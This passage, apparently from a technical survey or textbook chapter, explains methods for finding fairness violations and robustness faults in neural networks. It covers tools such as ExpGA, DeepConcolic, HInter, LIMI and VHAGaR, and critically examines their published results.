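Text needs more preparation. ExpGA uses a graph of related words to find words, such as "actor", that refer to a protected attribute, and then compares "actor" with "actress". A word like "master" becomes "male master" and "female master". Texts differ in length, so exchanging words between two reviews would produce nonsense. ExpGA therefore makes a separate population from each seed by replacing 20 words, one at a time, with similar words. A poor replacement, such as "famous" for "excellent", makes the review read oddly, but it appears in both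 members of the pair, so they still differ only in gender.

Fan and colleagues tested ExpGA on IMDB film reviews, with gender as the protected attribute. On one neural network, 5.6% of the inputs that ExpGA tested were discriminatory, and each took about 16 seconds to find. For an earlier tool, MT-NLP, the figures were 0.64% and 91 seconds. Fan and colleagues copied MT-NLP's figures from its paper because its code was unavailable, so the times are only roughly comparable.

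### Solving path constraints from an explanation

LIME can also supply constraints for a solver. Testers of ordinary programs have long used symbolic execution, which runs a program on one input and records the condition at each branch. Negating one condition and solving the resulting constraints gives an input that takes a different path. A neural network has no short list of readable branches, so Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models*, take the conditions from a small decision tree that approximates the model near one input. Their tool, Symbolic Generation (SG), is listed in the table above.

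Suppose the tree approves an applicant because savings are at least 6, income is at least 3 and years in the job are at least 2, with confidences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. SG has two ways to continue:

- The undirected search negates a condition with high confidence, keeps the conditions above it and drops those below. It might ask for savings of at least 6 and income below 3, with any number of years in the job. This moves to a different part of the domain.
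- The directed search starts only after SG has found a violation. It negates a condition with low confidence and keeps all the others, so here it would ask for less than 2 years in the job. The new applicant probably gets the same treatment as the old one.

The tree only approximates the model, so a solution may not take the path the tree predicts. This can waste a test, but it can't produce a false violation, because SG runs the real model on every applicant it generates. PyFair avoids the approximation by taking its path constraints from the network itself.

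Agarwal and colleagues compared SG with Themis on 12 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 tests each. On average, 30.3% of SG's tests found discrimination, compared with 6.4% for Themis. All the models were logistic regressions, which have no hidden neurons, so the result provides little evidence about neural networks.

The average also doesn't show how much SG's results depend on its seeds. For sex in the German credit data, SG tried two seeds and found one violation. The directed search then used the other 998 tests and found 597 violations, all derived from one applicant. On a fraud dataset where the seeds contained no violation, SG found none in 656 tests, while Themis found 3 in 999 random tests.

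### What coverage measures

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Testers try to reach untested lines because they could contain undetected faults. *DeepXplore* (2017) adapted this idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold.

Finer criteria soon followed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides the range of values each neuron takes in training into *k* sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If a neuron ranges from 0 to 10 in training and *k* is 5, tests that give it the values 1, 1.5 and 9 cover two of the five sections. Boundary coverage measures whether tests produce values outside the training range, here below 0 or above 10.

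A fuzzer, a program that tests software with a stream of altered inputs, can use any of these criteria to decide which inputs to keep. For pairs, the loop looks like this:

1. Take a stored pair and change its shared features or its difference.
2. Run the network on both inputs and report the pair if it violates the property.
3. Store the new pair if either input has reached something that no earlier input reached.

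The third step lets the search progress without a fitness function. A pair that activates a new neuron stays in the collection even if its two outputs are identical, and later changes to it may lead to a violation.

### Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults

A good coverage measure should be higher for test sets that find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, checked whether this holds for neuron coverage. They modified two standard attacks, one of them PGD, by adding a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. By varying the settings, they made 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car. They compared each set's coverage with the attack's success rate.

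Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to be associated with less natural images, with 44 of 64 correlations negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't conclude that it is useless, and they note that they measured correlation, not causation.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), an earlier short paper, offers a reason for the weak link. Such criteria divide a network's behaviour into small cells, and the paper finds adversarial examples spread throughout them. If almost every cell contains a fault, reaching a new cell gives little advantage in finding one. The paper argues that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the attack that generated the inputs.

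Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In one small example, Harel-Canada and colleagues get 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75, for the same network and input. This may help explain why published figures differ so much. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, leaving too few uncovered to guide a long search.

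Researchers have responded with new criteria. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data, rather than which parts of the network the input covers. Another criterion uses the distribution of values across a whole layer, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews it. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well coverage criteria work for language models. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), falsification tools use coverage to choose seeds and decide which inputs to keep, but researchers have done little to build it into the later search for the network's weakest local robustness.

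### Covering pairs

Most of this research looks for faults in single inputs. A further difficulty with pairs is that a test can reach full neuron coverage without comparing any two inputs. In the loan network, one applicant with *x* = 10 and *s* = 1 activates both hidden neurons, which gives 100% coverage.

A stricter tester could ask for pairs in which a neuron is off for one applicant and on for the other. The second neuron, ReLU(2*x* + 20*s* − 29), is always off when *s* = 0, and it is on when *s* = 1 and *x* is at least 5. Any pair in bands 5 to 10 qualifies, but only the pair in band 5 is a violation, so a tester who stopped at the first qualifying pair could easily miss it.

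Larger networks have far more combinations. If single inputs have reached 1,000 different on-off patterns, those patterns form a million ordered pairs. The input relation rules out many of these pairs, but a list of the patterns reached by single inputs doesn't show which of the remaining pairs a search has tried.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepConcolic, a tool whose testing goals can involve two inputs. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the network on real inputs to find the one closest to meeting an unmet goal, then solves for a new input that meets it. To switch on a neuron, for instance, it fixes the on-off state of every neuron in the earlier layers. This makes the network linear up to that point, so a linear programming solver can find the nearest input that switches the neuron on.

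One of its goals for two inputs is sign-sign coverage. For each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the next, the goal is to find two inputs between which both neurons switch state while the rest of the first layer stays the same. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons each have 10,000 such neuron pairs to cover. The resulting input pairs show how one neuron affects another, but they don't necessarily violate any property of the outputs. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, 0.02% of the tests generated for sign-sign coverage were adversarial examples, compared with 13.93% of those for plain neuron coverage. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.36% and 0.79%.

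DeepConcolic's Lipschitz search is more relevant here, because its goal is itself a violating pair. Given a proposed bound *L* and a test image *t*₀, it looks for two inputs near *t*₀ whose outputs differ by more than *L* times the distance between them. (The printed formula measures the outputs at layer 1, the input layer, which would make the ratio 1 for every pair. This is presumably a slip.) The search alternates between the two inputs:

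1. Move *t*₁ within a distance Δ of *t*₀ to make its output as different as possible from the output at *t*₀.
2. Hold *t*₁ still and move *t*₂ within the same region, away from the output at *t*₁.
3. Repeat with the roles exchanged until the ratio stops improving. Stop early if any pair has a ratio above *L*.

Each move uses compass search, a gradient-free method that tries steps up and down along the coordinates and takes smaller steps when none helps.

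Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with random pairs on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For one MNIST image, the largest ratio among 1,000,000 random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. This is good evidence that random sampling misses steep pairs, but the comparison doesn't include a gradient search on the ratio.

The method can also miss a violation because it maximises the change in output rather than the ratio. In the loan network with *s* = 1, *t*₀ = 4, Δ = 1 and a proposed bound of 2.5, moving *t*₁ up to 5 changes the score by 2, for a ratio of 2. Moving *t*₂ down to 3 increases the difference in score to 3, but the inputs are now 2 apart, so the ratio falls to 1.5. The search then stops, missing the pair 4.5 and 5, which has a ratio of 3.

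For tabular data, a tester can cover combinations of feature values instead of neurons. *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing* (Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada, 2021) covers these combinations because the results of random discrimination tests vary between runs. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022) use 2-way testing, which includes every permitted combination of values for every two features. They expect this to work because a violation may depend on only a few features.

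Their example is a university admissions model with three genders, four races, ten states and eight ranges of final score. Testing every combination would take 960 applicants, but 80 are enough for 2-way coverage. For each of the 80, a second tool searches for a change of gender or race that changes the decision. It finds that the model admits a white man from California with a score of 92 but rejects a black woman with the same state and score.

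Patel and colleagues tested 12 models, built from three datasets and four learning algorithms, and in some cases more than 40% of the tests revealed a violation. Their approach guarantees that, for any permitted combination of two non-protected values, such as a state and a score range, the tester has checked at least one applicant with that combination against versions of the same applicant with other protected values.

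Despite this guarantee, the method can miss violations, such as one that needs three particular non-protected values. It also groups the values of a numerical feature into at most eight ranges when there are many, and each test uses one random value from a range. The loan network has eleven savings bands, so if bands 5 and 6 share a range, the test may use band 6 instead of 5 and miss the violation. The method also learns constraints from the training data, which can exclude realistic inputs. In the admissions example, it learns that applicants from Georgia score below 90, so the test set never includes a Georgian with 95, even though one could apply.

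### Pairs of prompts

A tester can change the words that describe a person in a language model's input and compare the answers. *HInter* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) does this for two attributes at once, chosen from race, gender and body. The tool takes word pairs such as "man" and "woman" from a collection of annotated social media posts, uses them to replace words in existing documents, and runs the model on the original and altered text. It tries the replacements systematically, without a fitness function.

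Souani and colleagues tested 18 models on film reviews and four kinds of legal text. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and versions of BERT, which are all old now. Overall, 14.61% of the altered texts changed the model's answer. In 16.62% of those cases, neither of the two replacements changed the answer by itself.

The overall rate combines very different tasks. GPT-3.5's answer changed for 7.12% of the altered film reviews, which it could label only "positive" or "negative". It changed for 91% of the altered European Union laws, for which the model picks several subject labels from a list of 100. With so many labels, almost any edit might change one. Replacing neutral words as a control would show how much of the 91% is due to race, gender or body. Free-text answers are even harder to compare, and *GenFair* (2025) requires only that their tone stay the same.

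HInter also has to check that the altered text keeps the meaning that matters to the task. It compares the parts of speech and grammatical structure of the original and altered texts, and it discarded 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts because they didn't match. But two sentences can have the same grammar and different meanings. In one of the paper's examples, a review calls *The Aristocats* "so funny and cute". HInter changes "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly". Both "cute" and "manly" are adjectives, so the text passes the check. GPT-3.5's answer changes from "positive" to "negative", and HInter counts this as hidden bias. But "cute" is praise for a cartoon about cats and "manly" is at best puzzling, so the answer may have changed simply because the review became less favourable.

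The check can also discard real violations, because texts with different grammatical structures can have the same meaning. Souani and colleagues count all 7.6 million changed answers among the discarded texts as false positives, about ten times as many as the 0.8 million they accept. In a sample, the writing tool Grammarly gave the discarded texts an average score of 73.4, compared with 78.4 for the originals, so many of them were probably readable English and some may have been real violations.

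*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) checks meaning more directly. A language model rewrites the text, and a two-stage semantic check filters out rewrites that may be invalid. The check should catch a change like "cute" to "manly" more often than a grammar check would, but it can also be wrong, so a tester should read a sample of both the accepted and the rejected pairs before reporting a rate.

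## Checking and measuring the pairs found

A search often runs on a convenient copy of the model, which takes encoded inputs and has its own decision threshold. A pair that violates the property in this copy may not violate it in the deployed system, so a tester has to check the pair there before reporting a fault.

### Replaying the pair

The tester should turn both inputs back into ordinary form entries, submit them to the deployed system and compare the final decisions. The check then uses the system's real preprocessing, number format and threshold.

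Changing only the decision threshold can change which pairs violate the property. In the small loan network, the only violation is in savings band 5, where the scores are −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the bank converts scores to probabilities and approves only applicants above 0.7. It then refuses both applicants in band 5, whose probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62. In band 6 the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.97, so the bank refuses one applicant and approves the other. A search that used the old threshold would report the pair in band 5 and miss the one in band 6. Rounding can have a similar effect on scores very close to the threshold.

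Decoding can break the input relation. Suppose the property compares a woman and a man whose other features may each differ by up to 0.05 after normalisation, and a gradient search returns this pair:

| Input | Woman | Man | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings (scaled) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Occupation: teacher | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Occupation: plumber | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Occupation after decoding | teacher | plumber | different |

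The pair passes in normalised coordinates. But the form allows only one occupation, and decoding picks the largest entry, so the woman becomes a teacher and the man a plumber. When the system encodes them again, they differ by 1 in both occupation entries, so occupation might explain the different decisions. The tester can give both applicants the same occupation, first teacher, then plumber, and see whether the decisions still differ. The tester also needs to recheck the domain constraints after decoding, because it can push a value out of range.

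Some systems, such as language models that pick words partly at random, can give different answers to the same input. If a system approves an applicant 90% of the time regardless of the sex listed on the form, two runs will still disagree 18% of the time. The tester has to run each input many times and compare the approval rates. With 100 runs each, rates of 90% and 70% are strong evidence of a difference, but 90% and 86% are not. These runs should be separate from those used in the search, because a search that tries thousands of pairs will find some that disagreed by luck.

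### Violations, real people and wrongful treatment

Software can confirm by replay that a pair violates the formal property. Deciding whether applicants like those in the pair could exist, and whether treating them differently is wrong, requires data, knowledge of the domain and often legal advice.

Suppose age is a protected attribute, and a network refuses a loan to a 17-year-old but approves one for an otherwise identical 18-year-old. This pair violates individual fairness, and both applicants could exist. But if the law forbids lending to minors, the refusal is correct and the property should have covered only adults. A decision can also be wrongful without any violating pair, as with the delivery software that relied on features correlated with race.

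*Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a fairness bug as a mismatch between software and the fairness conditions its developers adopted. A useful bug report therefore states those conditions. A single pair doesn't show how many people a fault affects. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) contrasts searches for individual violations, which typically report only that violations exist, with statistical tests of differences between groups.

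### Searching for natural pairs

Many search tools can return unrealistic applicants, such as a ten-year-old who gets a loan. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents LIMI, a tool that searches for violations resembling real data and needs only the target model's outputs.

LIMI relies on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an artificial record, and the discriminator tries to tell artificial records from real ones. After training, most latent vectors should produce plausible people. LIMI then works like this:

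1. Generate a million records and run the target model on them.
2. Keep the records that the model classifies with a score above 0.7, and fit a flat boundary between the latent vectors of the two classes.
3. Move each latent vector straight to this boundary, and add one point on either side.
4. Turn the three points into records and change the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first record whose decision changes.

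If *w* is the vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary and *b* is the boundary's offset, step 3 computes

$$z_0 = z - (w^{\mathsf T}z + b)\,w,\qquad z_\pm = z_0 \pm \lambda w$$

For example, with *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −1, the latent vector (2, 1) is at distance 1 from the boundary and moves to (1.4, 0.2). With LIMI's usual λ of 0.3, the two side points are (1.58, 0.44) and (1.22, −0.04).

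The side points help because the flat boundary only approximates the real one. On a census network, LIMI found 56,637 discriminatory inputs on average without them and about 122,000 with them. A randomly chosen boundary without side points gave 8,418.

To measure naturalness, Xiao and colleagues compare the whole set of discriminatory inputs with the original dataset. Half of the score reflects how well each column matches, for instance whether each occupation is equally common in both, and half reflects how well the relationships between pairs of columns match. LIMI scored 80% to 83% in seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, while six earlier tools scored between 41% and 74%. Among these, the gradient-based tools ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair averaged about 69%, well above Aequitas, SG and ExpGA.

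This score can't show that any particular pair is realistic. An accurate result can also score badly. If a network discriminates only against elderly farmers, a correct set of violations contains only elderly farmers and so differs greatly from the full dataset. The generator also produces only one member of each pair. LIMI creates the other by changing the protected attribute, which can turn a realistic husband into a female husband. Xiao and colleagues found little correlation between protected attributes and other features, with an average of 0.09 in the census data, but a low average doesn't rule out a strong correlation between particular features, such as sex and being a husband.

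Across all the comparisons, LIMI found 9.4 times as many discriminatory inputs as the other tools on average, at 8.7 times the speed. Its speed advantage was much smaller for sex in the census data, where it found 41.7 inputs per second and ExpGA found 39.1. These speeds cover only the generation of test cases. Training the GAN took another 13 minutes on average, and including that time would reduce LIMI's speed for sex in the census data to about 30 inputs per second.

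### Why unnatural pairs still matter

An unnatural pair that violates a property still disproves it if the property's stated domain includes that pair (for example, if the domain includes ten-year-old borrowers). The tester can exclude children and search again, but the written property has to exclude them too. Otherwise it would still cover cases where the tester knows it is false.

An impossible pair can also reveal a fault that affects real people. Suppose a search finds a violation between a woman and a man in savings band 5, both aged 19 with forty years of work experience. If the network ignores work experience, the same violation exists for 19-year-olds with one year of experience. The tester can look for such cases by replacing the implausible values with values from real records, a few at a time, and rerunning the model.

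A search restricted to natural inputs can instead miss real violations. A GAN trained on past customers will rarely produce people who are rare in the data, and those may be the people a network treats most erratically. The risk is greater with little data, and one of LIMI's four datasets, on German credit, had only 600 records.

### Changing one attribute and freezing the rest

The usual fairness test changes a protected attribute and keeps everything else fixed. The changed input can describe somebody who doesn't exist, because other features depend on that attribute. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists unrealistic tests and false positives among the resulting problems.

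In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) checked 100 test cases from the census data by hand. They compared the usual test, which changes only sex, with one that also adjusts related features. The usual test flagged 20.4% of the cases that were fair after adjustment and missed 27.5% of those that were discriminatory. These rates match 10 of 49 fair cases and 14 of 51 discriminatory ones, so about a fifth of the flagged cases (10 of 47) were false alarms.

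In one false alarm, the model predicted an income above $50,000 for a black male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week and whose relationship status was "husband". Changing only his sex lowered the prediction. After the tester also changed "husband" to "wife", the model again predicted the higher income.

People disagree about which adjustments to make. When 17 students tried to build realistic counterparts, some thought a separated person could still count as a husband or wife. Reviewers accepted the new applicants as realistic in all 12 reviews of the results, but judged them too different from the originals in 6.

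Causal definitions of fairness address this with a model of which features affect which. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same when the protected attribute changes and every feature that depends on it changes accordingly. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiring program that reads only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank is better. The program hires anyone whose rank is 5 or less, or whose years of experience minus rank is greater than −5. In the causal model, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to the rank.

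An applicant from outside that group with 13 years of experience and rank 16 scores 13 − 16 = −3, so the program hires them. If the same applicant belonged to the group, their rank would be 21 and their score −8, so the program would reject them. A test that changed only ethnicity would find no different decisions, because the program doesn't use ethnicity as an input. With the causal adjustment to rank, 2,250 of 30,000 simulated applicants received a different decision.

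The result depends on how accurate the causal model is. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that testers may not know all the links between a neural network's inputs, so some adjusted pairs may be invalid. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* estimates the links from data, but its method assumes that they are linear, which is a strong assumption for categories coded as numbers, such as marital status. Even a correct model doesn't determine whether an employer may rely on college rank at all. Testers should report which features they changed along with the protected attribute, so that readers can judge whether those changes were acceptable.

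### Counting pairs and counting faults

A search can report the same fault many times, as ADF's local phase can. The invented example below shows how this affects the common measures of a search. Each search tests 4,000 pairs in 100 seconds.

| Measure | Search A | Search B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violating pairs reported | 1,250 | 12 |
| Unique violating pairs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Success rate (unique pairs per test) | 25% | 0.25% |
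| Unique pairs per second | 10 | 0.1 |
| Time to first pair | 8 s | 3 s |
| Spread (separate faults found) | 1 | 10 |
| Median difference in approval probability | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Search A found one fault and repeated it with 1,000 combinations of values in fields that the network ignores. Search B found ten different faults, once each. A looks 100 times better when measured by unique pairs, success rate or speed. Removing exact duplicates hardly changes this, because A's pairs all differ in some field that the network ignores.

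The time to the first pair is the relevant measure for someone who only wants to refute the property. An auditor who wants to know which kinds of applicant are at risk needs B's spread. The size of the output difference can help decide which fault to investigate first, although a small difference near the threshold can still lead to someone being refused a loan.

There is no standard way to count separate faults. One simple method is to reset each shared feature to a common value and keep the change if the violation remains. Search A's 1,000 pairs would then collapse into one. Another is to group violations that seem to have the same cause. I&D, a tool from *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), calculates how much each feature contributed to the model's output and clusters the discriminatory inputs by these contributions.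 (HyFair's clusters are different, since they group the outcomes that one person could receive.)

Akash and colleagues' tool, Remi, instead fits a decision tree that separates fair pairs from unfair ones. In a program that predicts reoffending, one rule covered all 206 discriminatory inputs: age at most 20.5 and at most 3.5 prior offences. The number of rules doesn't always match the number of faults. For the hiring program, Remi used 97 rules to describe the effect of a single link between ethnicity and college rank.

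Repeating published comparisons is often difficult. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried 41 fairness-testing tools and found only five that they could install and use within two hours. Themis, Aequitas, ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, DICE and ExpGA were among the other 36.

### Retraining on the pairs found

Developers often try to repair a network by adding violating pairs to its training data. The new examples need labels, but a violating pair doesn't show which of its two inconsistent decisions is right. According to Huang and colleagues, ADF and EIDIG sample 5% of the discriminatory inputs they generate, label them by majority vote and retrain the network on the enlarged dataset. I&D takes its votes from four kinds of model.

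The models that vote on the labels usually learn from the same biased data, so they may approve the man and refuse the woman, and retraining on those labels would reinforce the discrimination. A vote among four models can also tie. Giving both members of a pair the same label is safer.

Retraining can also damage the network. In Akash and colleagues' experiments, retraining on ExpGA's results raised one census network's count of discriminatory inputs from 16,445 to 24,718. Retraining on LIMI's results lowered the same network's count from 65,598 to 11,209, but it also lowered the network's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies high earners, to 0.00. Its accuracy was still 76%, about what a network would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone.

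A network that gives everyone the same answer has no violating pairs, so a lower count can mean that the network has become useless. The counts also look doubtful, because four separate retraining runs that ended with an F1 score of 0.00 left almost the same number of discriminatory inputs, either 11,208 or 11,209.

Remi sends applicants who match its rules to a human reviewer, without changing the network. For the hiring program, this reduced the number of discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent 2,670 applicants to review even though the decisions about them were not discriminatory.

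The pairs used to repair a network can't also test the repair, because the network may have learned only those examples. I&D's evaluation partly has this problem. For sex in the census data, ADF found 781 discriminatory inputs by itself and 1,134 with I&D's seeds. The experiment retrained one network on each set and tested both on all 1,915 inputs. This favours I&D, because its network had already seen 59% of the test inputs, while the other had seen 41%. Retraining on ADF's own set left 741 discriminatory inputs, and retraining on the I&D set left 223. If the two sets don't overlap, the networks must have corrected at least 393 and 558 inputs they had not trained on, so both learned more than their own examples.

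Holding back a random half of the pairs is a poor test of the retrained network when most pairs are near-copies, because each test pair then has near-copies in the training set. The tester should keep all the pairs from one fault on the same side of the split. A better test is a new search on the retrained network, with new seeds and preferably another tool. PyFair still found a violating pair in every network it tested that had been retrained using ADF or EIDIG.

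Random inputs and real records provide another check, independent of the search. Xiao and colleagues used both after retraining on LIMI's results. On the bank network, the share of random inputs that were discriminatory by age fell from 25.8% to 13.2%, and the share of real records from 27.9% to 17.0%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Retraining on ExpGA's results reduced the share of random inputs only to 24.4%, so LIMI's more natural examples seem to make better training data. Even so, more than half of the discrimination remained after retraining on LIMI's results.

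## Combining search with sound verifiers

Violating pairs may remain in a retrained network even if a new search finds none. A sound verifier can rule them out, but it is slow and often stops without an answer. Combining the two helps because the search finds violating pairs quickly, while the verifier puts an upper bound on how large any remaining violation can be.

### Bounds from below and above

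Choose a number that measures how badly a pair violates the property, and let *v*\* be its largest value over all admissible pairs. Any pair that a search finds proves that *v*\* is at least that pair's value. A sound verifier calculates a number that *v*\* can't exceed. Together they give

$$\text{best pair found} \;\le\; v^* \;\le\; \text{verifier's bound}$$

The gap between the two ends is what remains unknown.

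In the small loan network, let savings *x* be any number from 0 to 10, and measure a violation by the smaller of *N*(*x*, 1) and −*N*(*x*, 0). Suppose a search stops at *x* = 4.9, where the two values are 0.2 and 0.6, so the worst violation is at least 0.2. A simple verifier can bound the two values separately. *N*(*x*, 1) is at most 15.5 and −*N*(*x*, 0) is at most 5.5, so the smaller one can't exceed 5.5. The true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 5. More searching would raise the lower bound towards 0.5, and a more careful calculation would reduce the upper bound. An upper bound below zero would have proved that the network never discriminates in this direction.

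A verifier that returns only yes or no can also produce an interval if the user runs it at several thresholds. Athavale and colleagues use binary search to find the lowest confidence threshold at which a network is globally robust or fair. Suppose the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 1. A violation at 0.75 narrows the range to between 0.75 and 1, and a proof at 0.875 then narrows it to between 0.75 and 0.875, while a timeout leaves the range unchanged.

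### The hyper-adversarial attack

VHAGaR, the verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, states its search for the most confident input that can still be flipped as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable *a* that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If the ReLU's input *ẑ* lies between *l* and *u*, its output *z* must satisfy

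$$z \ge 0,\qquad z \ge \hat z,\qquad z \le u\,a,\qquad z \le \hat z - l\,(1-a)$$

With *a* = 0 these constraints force *z* to be 0, and with *a* = 1 they force it to equal *ẑ*. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of on-off variables, and a program about two inputs has twice as many as a program about one.

VHAGaR passes the program to Gurobi, a commercial solver that maintains and tightens an upper and a lower bound. The user can stop it at any time and still have a valid interval, which is why Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call VHAGaR an anytime verifier. To raise the lower bound, the solver needs inputs whose classification a perturbation can change, and gradient methods find those faster than a general-purpose solver does. VHAGaR therefore first runs a gradient search, called a hyper-adversarial attack. Because this search has no given image to start from, as an ordinary attack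 does, it moves thousands of inputs at once.

To build the starting set, VHAGaR takes a dataset of images, adds an equal number of random ones, and runs the network on all of them. It keeps the inputs that the network assigns to class *c*, sorts them by class confidence, and picks 10,000 at even intervals from the list. The confidence at which the perturbation stops working isn't known in advance, but with a wide spread of confidences, some inputs will probably start near it.

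The attack then moves the inputs *xᵢ* and their perturbations together to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal C(x_i,c)\;-\;\lambda_i\,\mathcal C(x'_i,c)\Big]$$

where *x′ᵢ* is the perturbed version of *xᵢ*. The first term rewards confidence in class *c* before the perturbation, and the second penalises it afterwards. The two goals conflict, because a confident input is harder to flip. VHAGaR sets each λᵢ from the sizes of the two gradients so that the pull towards a flip is 1.01 times as strong as the pull towards confidence. The version it actually runs aims at one chosen target class, and it stops pushing the perturbed input once the network has put it safely in that class.

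The earlier loan network with *s* = 1 illustrates this balance. Changing *x* by up to 0.1 can lower a score near the threshold by 0.3. An input with a score of 0.4 still scores 0.1 after the perturbation, so it hasn't flipped. The flip and confidence gradients have the same size, but the pull towards a flip is 1% stronger, so the score slowly falls. An input with a score of 0.1 has already flipped, so only the pull towards confidence remains and its score rises. Both scores end up at about 0.3, the true maximum. In an example from Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, six inputs start with confidences of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and all converge to the true maximum of 2.

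### What the solver receives

When the attack ends, VHAGaR keeps the inputs that are still in class *c* and whose perturbed versions are in the target class. It adds the highest class confidence among them to the program as a lower-bound constraint. The solver can then discard any combination of on-off choices that can't lead to a higher confidence.

This use of the bound requires the pair to be genuine. If a rounding error made the bound higher than the true maximum, the program would have no solution, and the solver would wrongly report that no such input exists. It is therefore worth replaying the pair before passing its value to the solver.

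VHAGaR also uses the attack's results to give the solver hints. If a neuron is on in more than 95% of the successful inputs, VHAGaR suggests "on" as its starting value, and likewise for "off". It makes separate suggestions for the perturbed copies and none for neurons that vary more. The solver can abandon a hint, so a bad one wastes time but can't make the answer wrong.

Separately from the attack, VHAGaR adds constraints that link the two copies of the network. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. Any first-layer neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on-off variable can serve for both. If a neuron has a positive weight on that pixel, its value can only stay the same or fall. Such relations often carry over to later layers. In one small example with six hidden neurons, the two copies need twelve on-off variables, and these relations remove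 three of them. The same reduction is possible for fairness properties. In the loan network, the hidden neuron ReLU(*x*) doesn't depend on the protected attribute, so it has the same value for both applicants.

VHAGaR solves one program for each target class and reports the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound. If the intervals for two target classes are 2 to 4 and 3 to 3.5, the overall answer lies between 3 and 4. The separate intervals also show how target classes differ. For one MNIST network and a small black square in the middle of the image, the bound was 2 for turning a 5 into a 4 and 13 for turning a 5 into a 0. An attacker with this perturbation can therefore turn some 5s into 0s even when the network's confidence in the 5 is much too high for the attacker to turn it into a 4.

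### How close the bounds come

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general network verifier, on image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. Each run had a three-hour limit. The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

The second number overstates Marabou's weakness. Marabou answers yes-or-no questions, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended it with a binary search over confidence levels. In their main tables, all of its upper bounds exceed the greatest confidence the network can assign to any input. Replacing them with that greatest confidence would have narrowed the gap without extra computation. But Marabou's lower bounds were also often poor. On the largest network, they were 0% or 1% of the greatest confidence in ten of eleven tests.

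VHAGaR's average hides some variation too. In 37 of the 50 cases in the main tables, its two bounds are within one percentage point of each other, measured against the greatest confidence. The widest gap is for a Fashion-MNIST network and small increases in brightness, where the answer could be anywhere from 17% to 52%. The table compares that case with a much easier one, a rotation of 10 degrees on the MNIST network called conv2:

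| Method | MNIST conv2, rotation | Minutes | Fashion-MNIST, brightness | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VHAGaR | 79% to 79% | 1.6 | 17% to 52% | 118 |
| Marabou | 0% to 595% | 180 | 14% to 130% | 180 |
| 70,000 dataset images | at least 15% | 1.0 | at least 2% | 0.4 |
| 70,000 random images | 0.7% on average | 0.9 | 0.5% on average | 0.6 |

The last two rows are sampling baselines. For each of 70,000 images, they compute the highest confidence at which the perturbation still changes the class. The dataset baseline reports the maximum over all its images, which is the right statistic for a lower bound. The random baseline reports the average, following an earlier sampling tool. An average is a poor estimate of the worst case, because one very confident image that changes class barely affects it. The narrow error margin of 0.05 points applies only to this average. So the published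 result that VHAGaR's lower bounds are 25.6 times as high as those from random sampling compares a maximum with an average.

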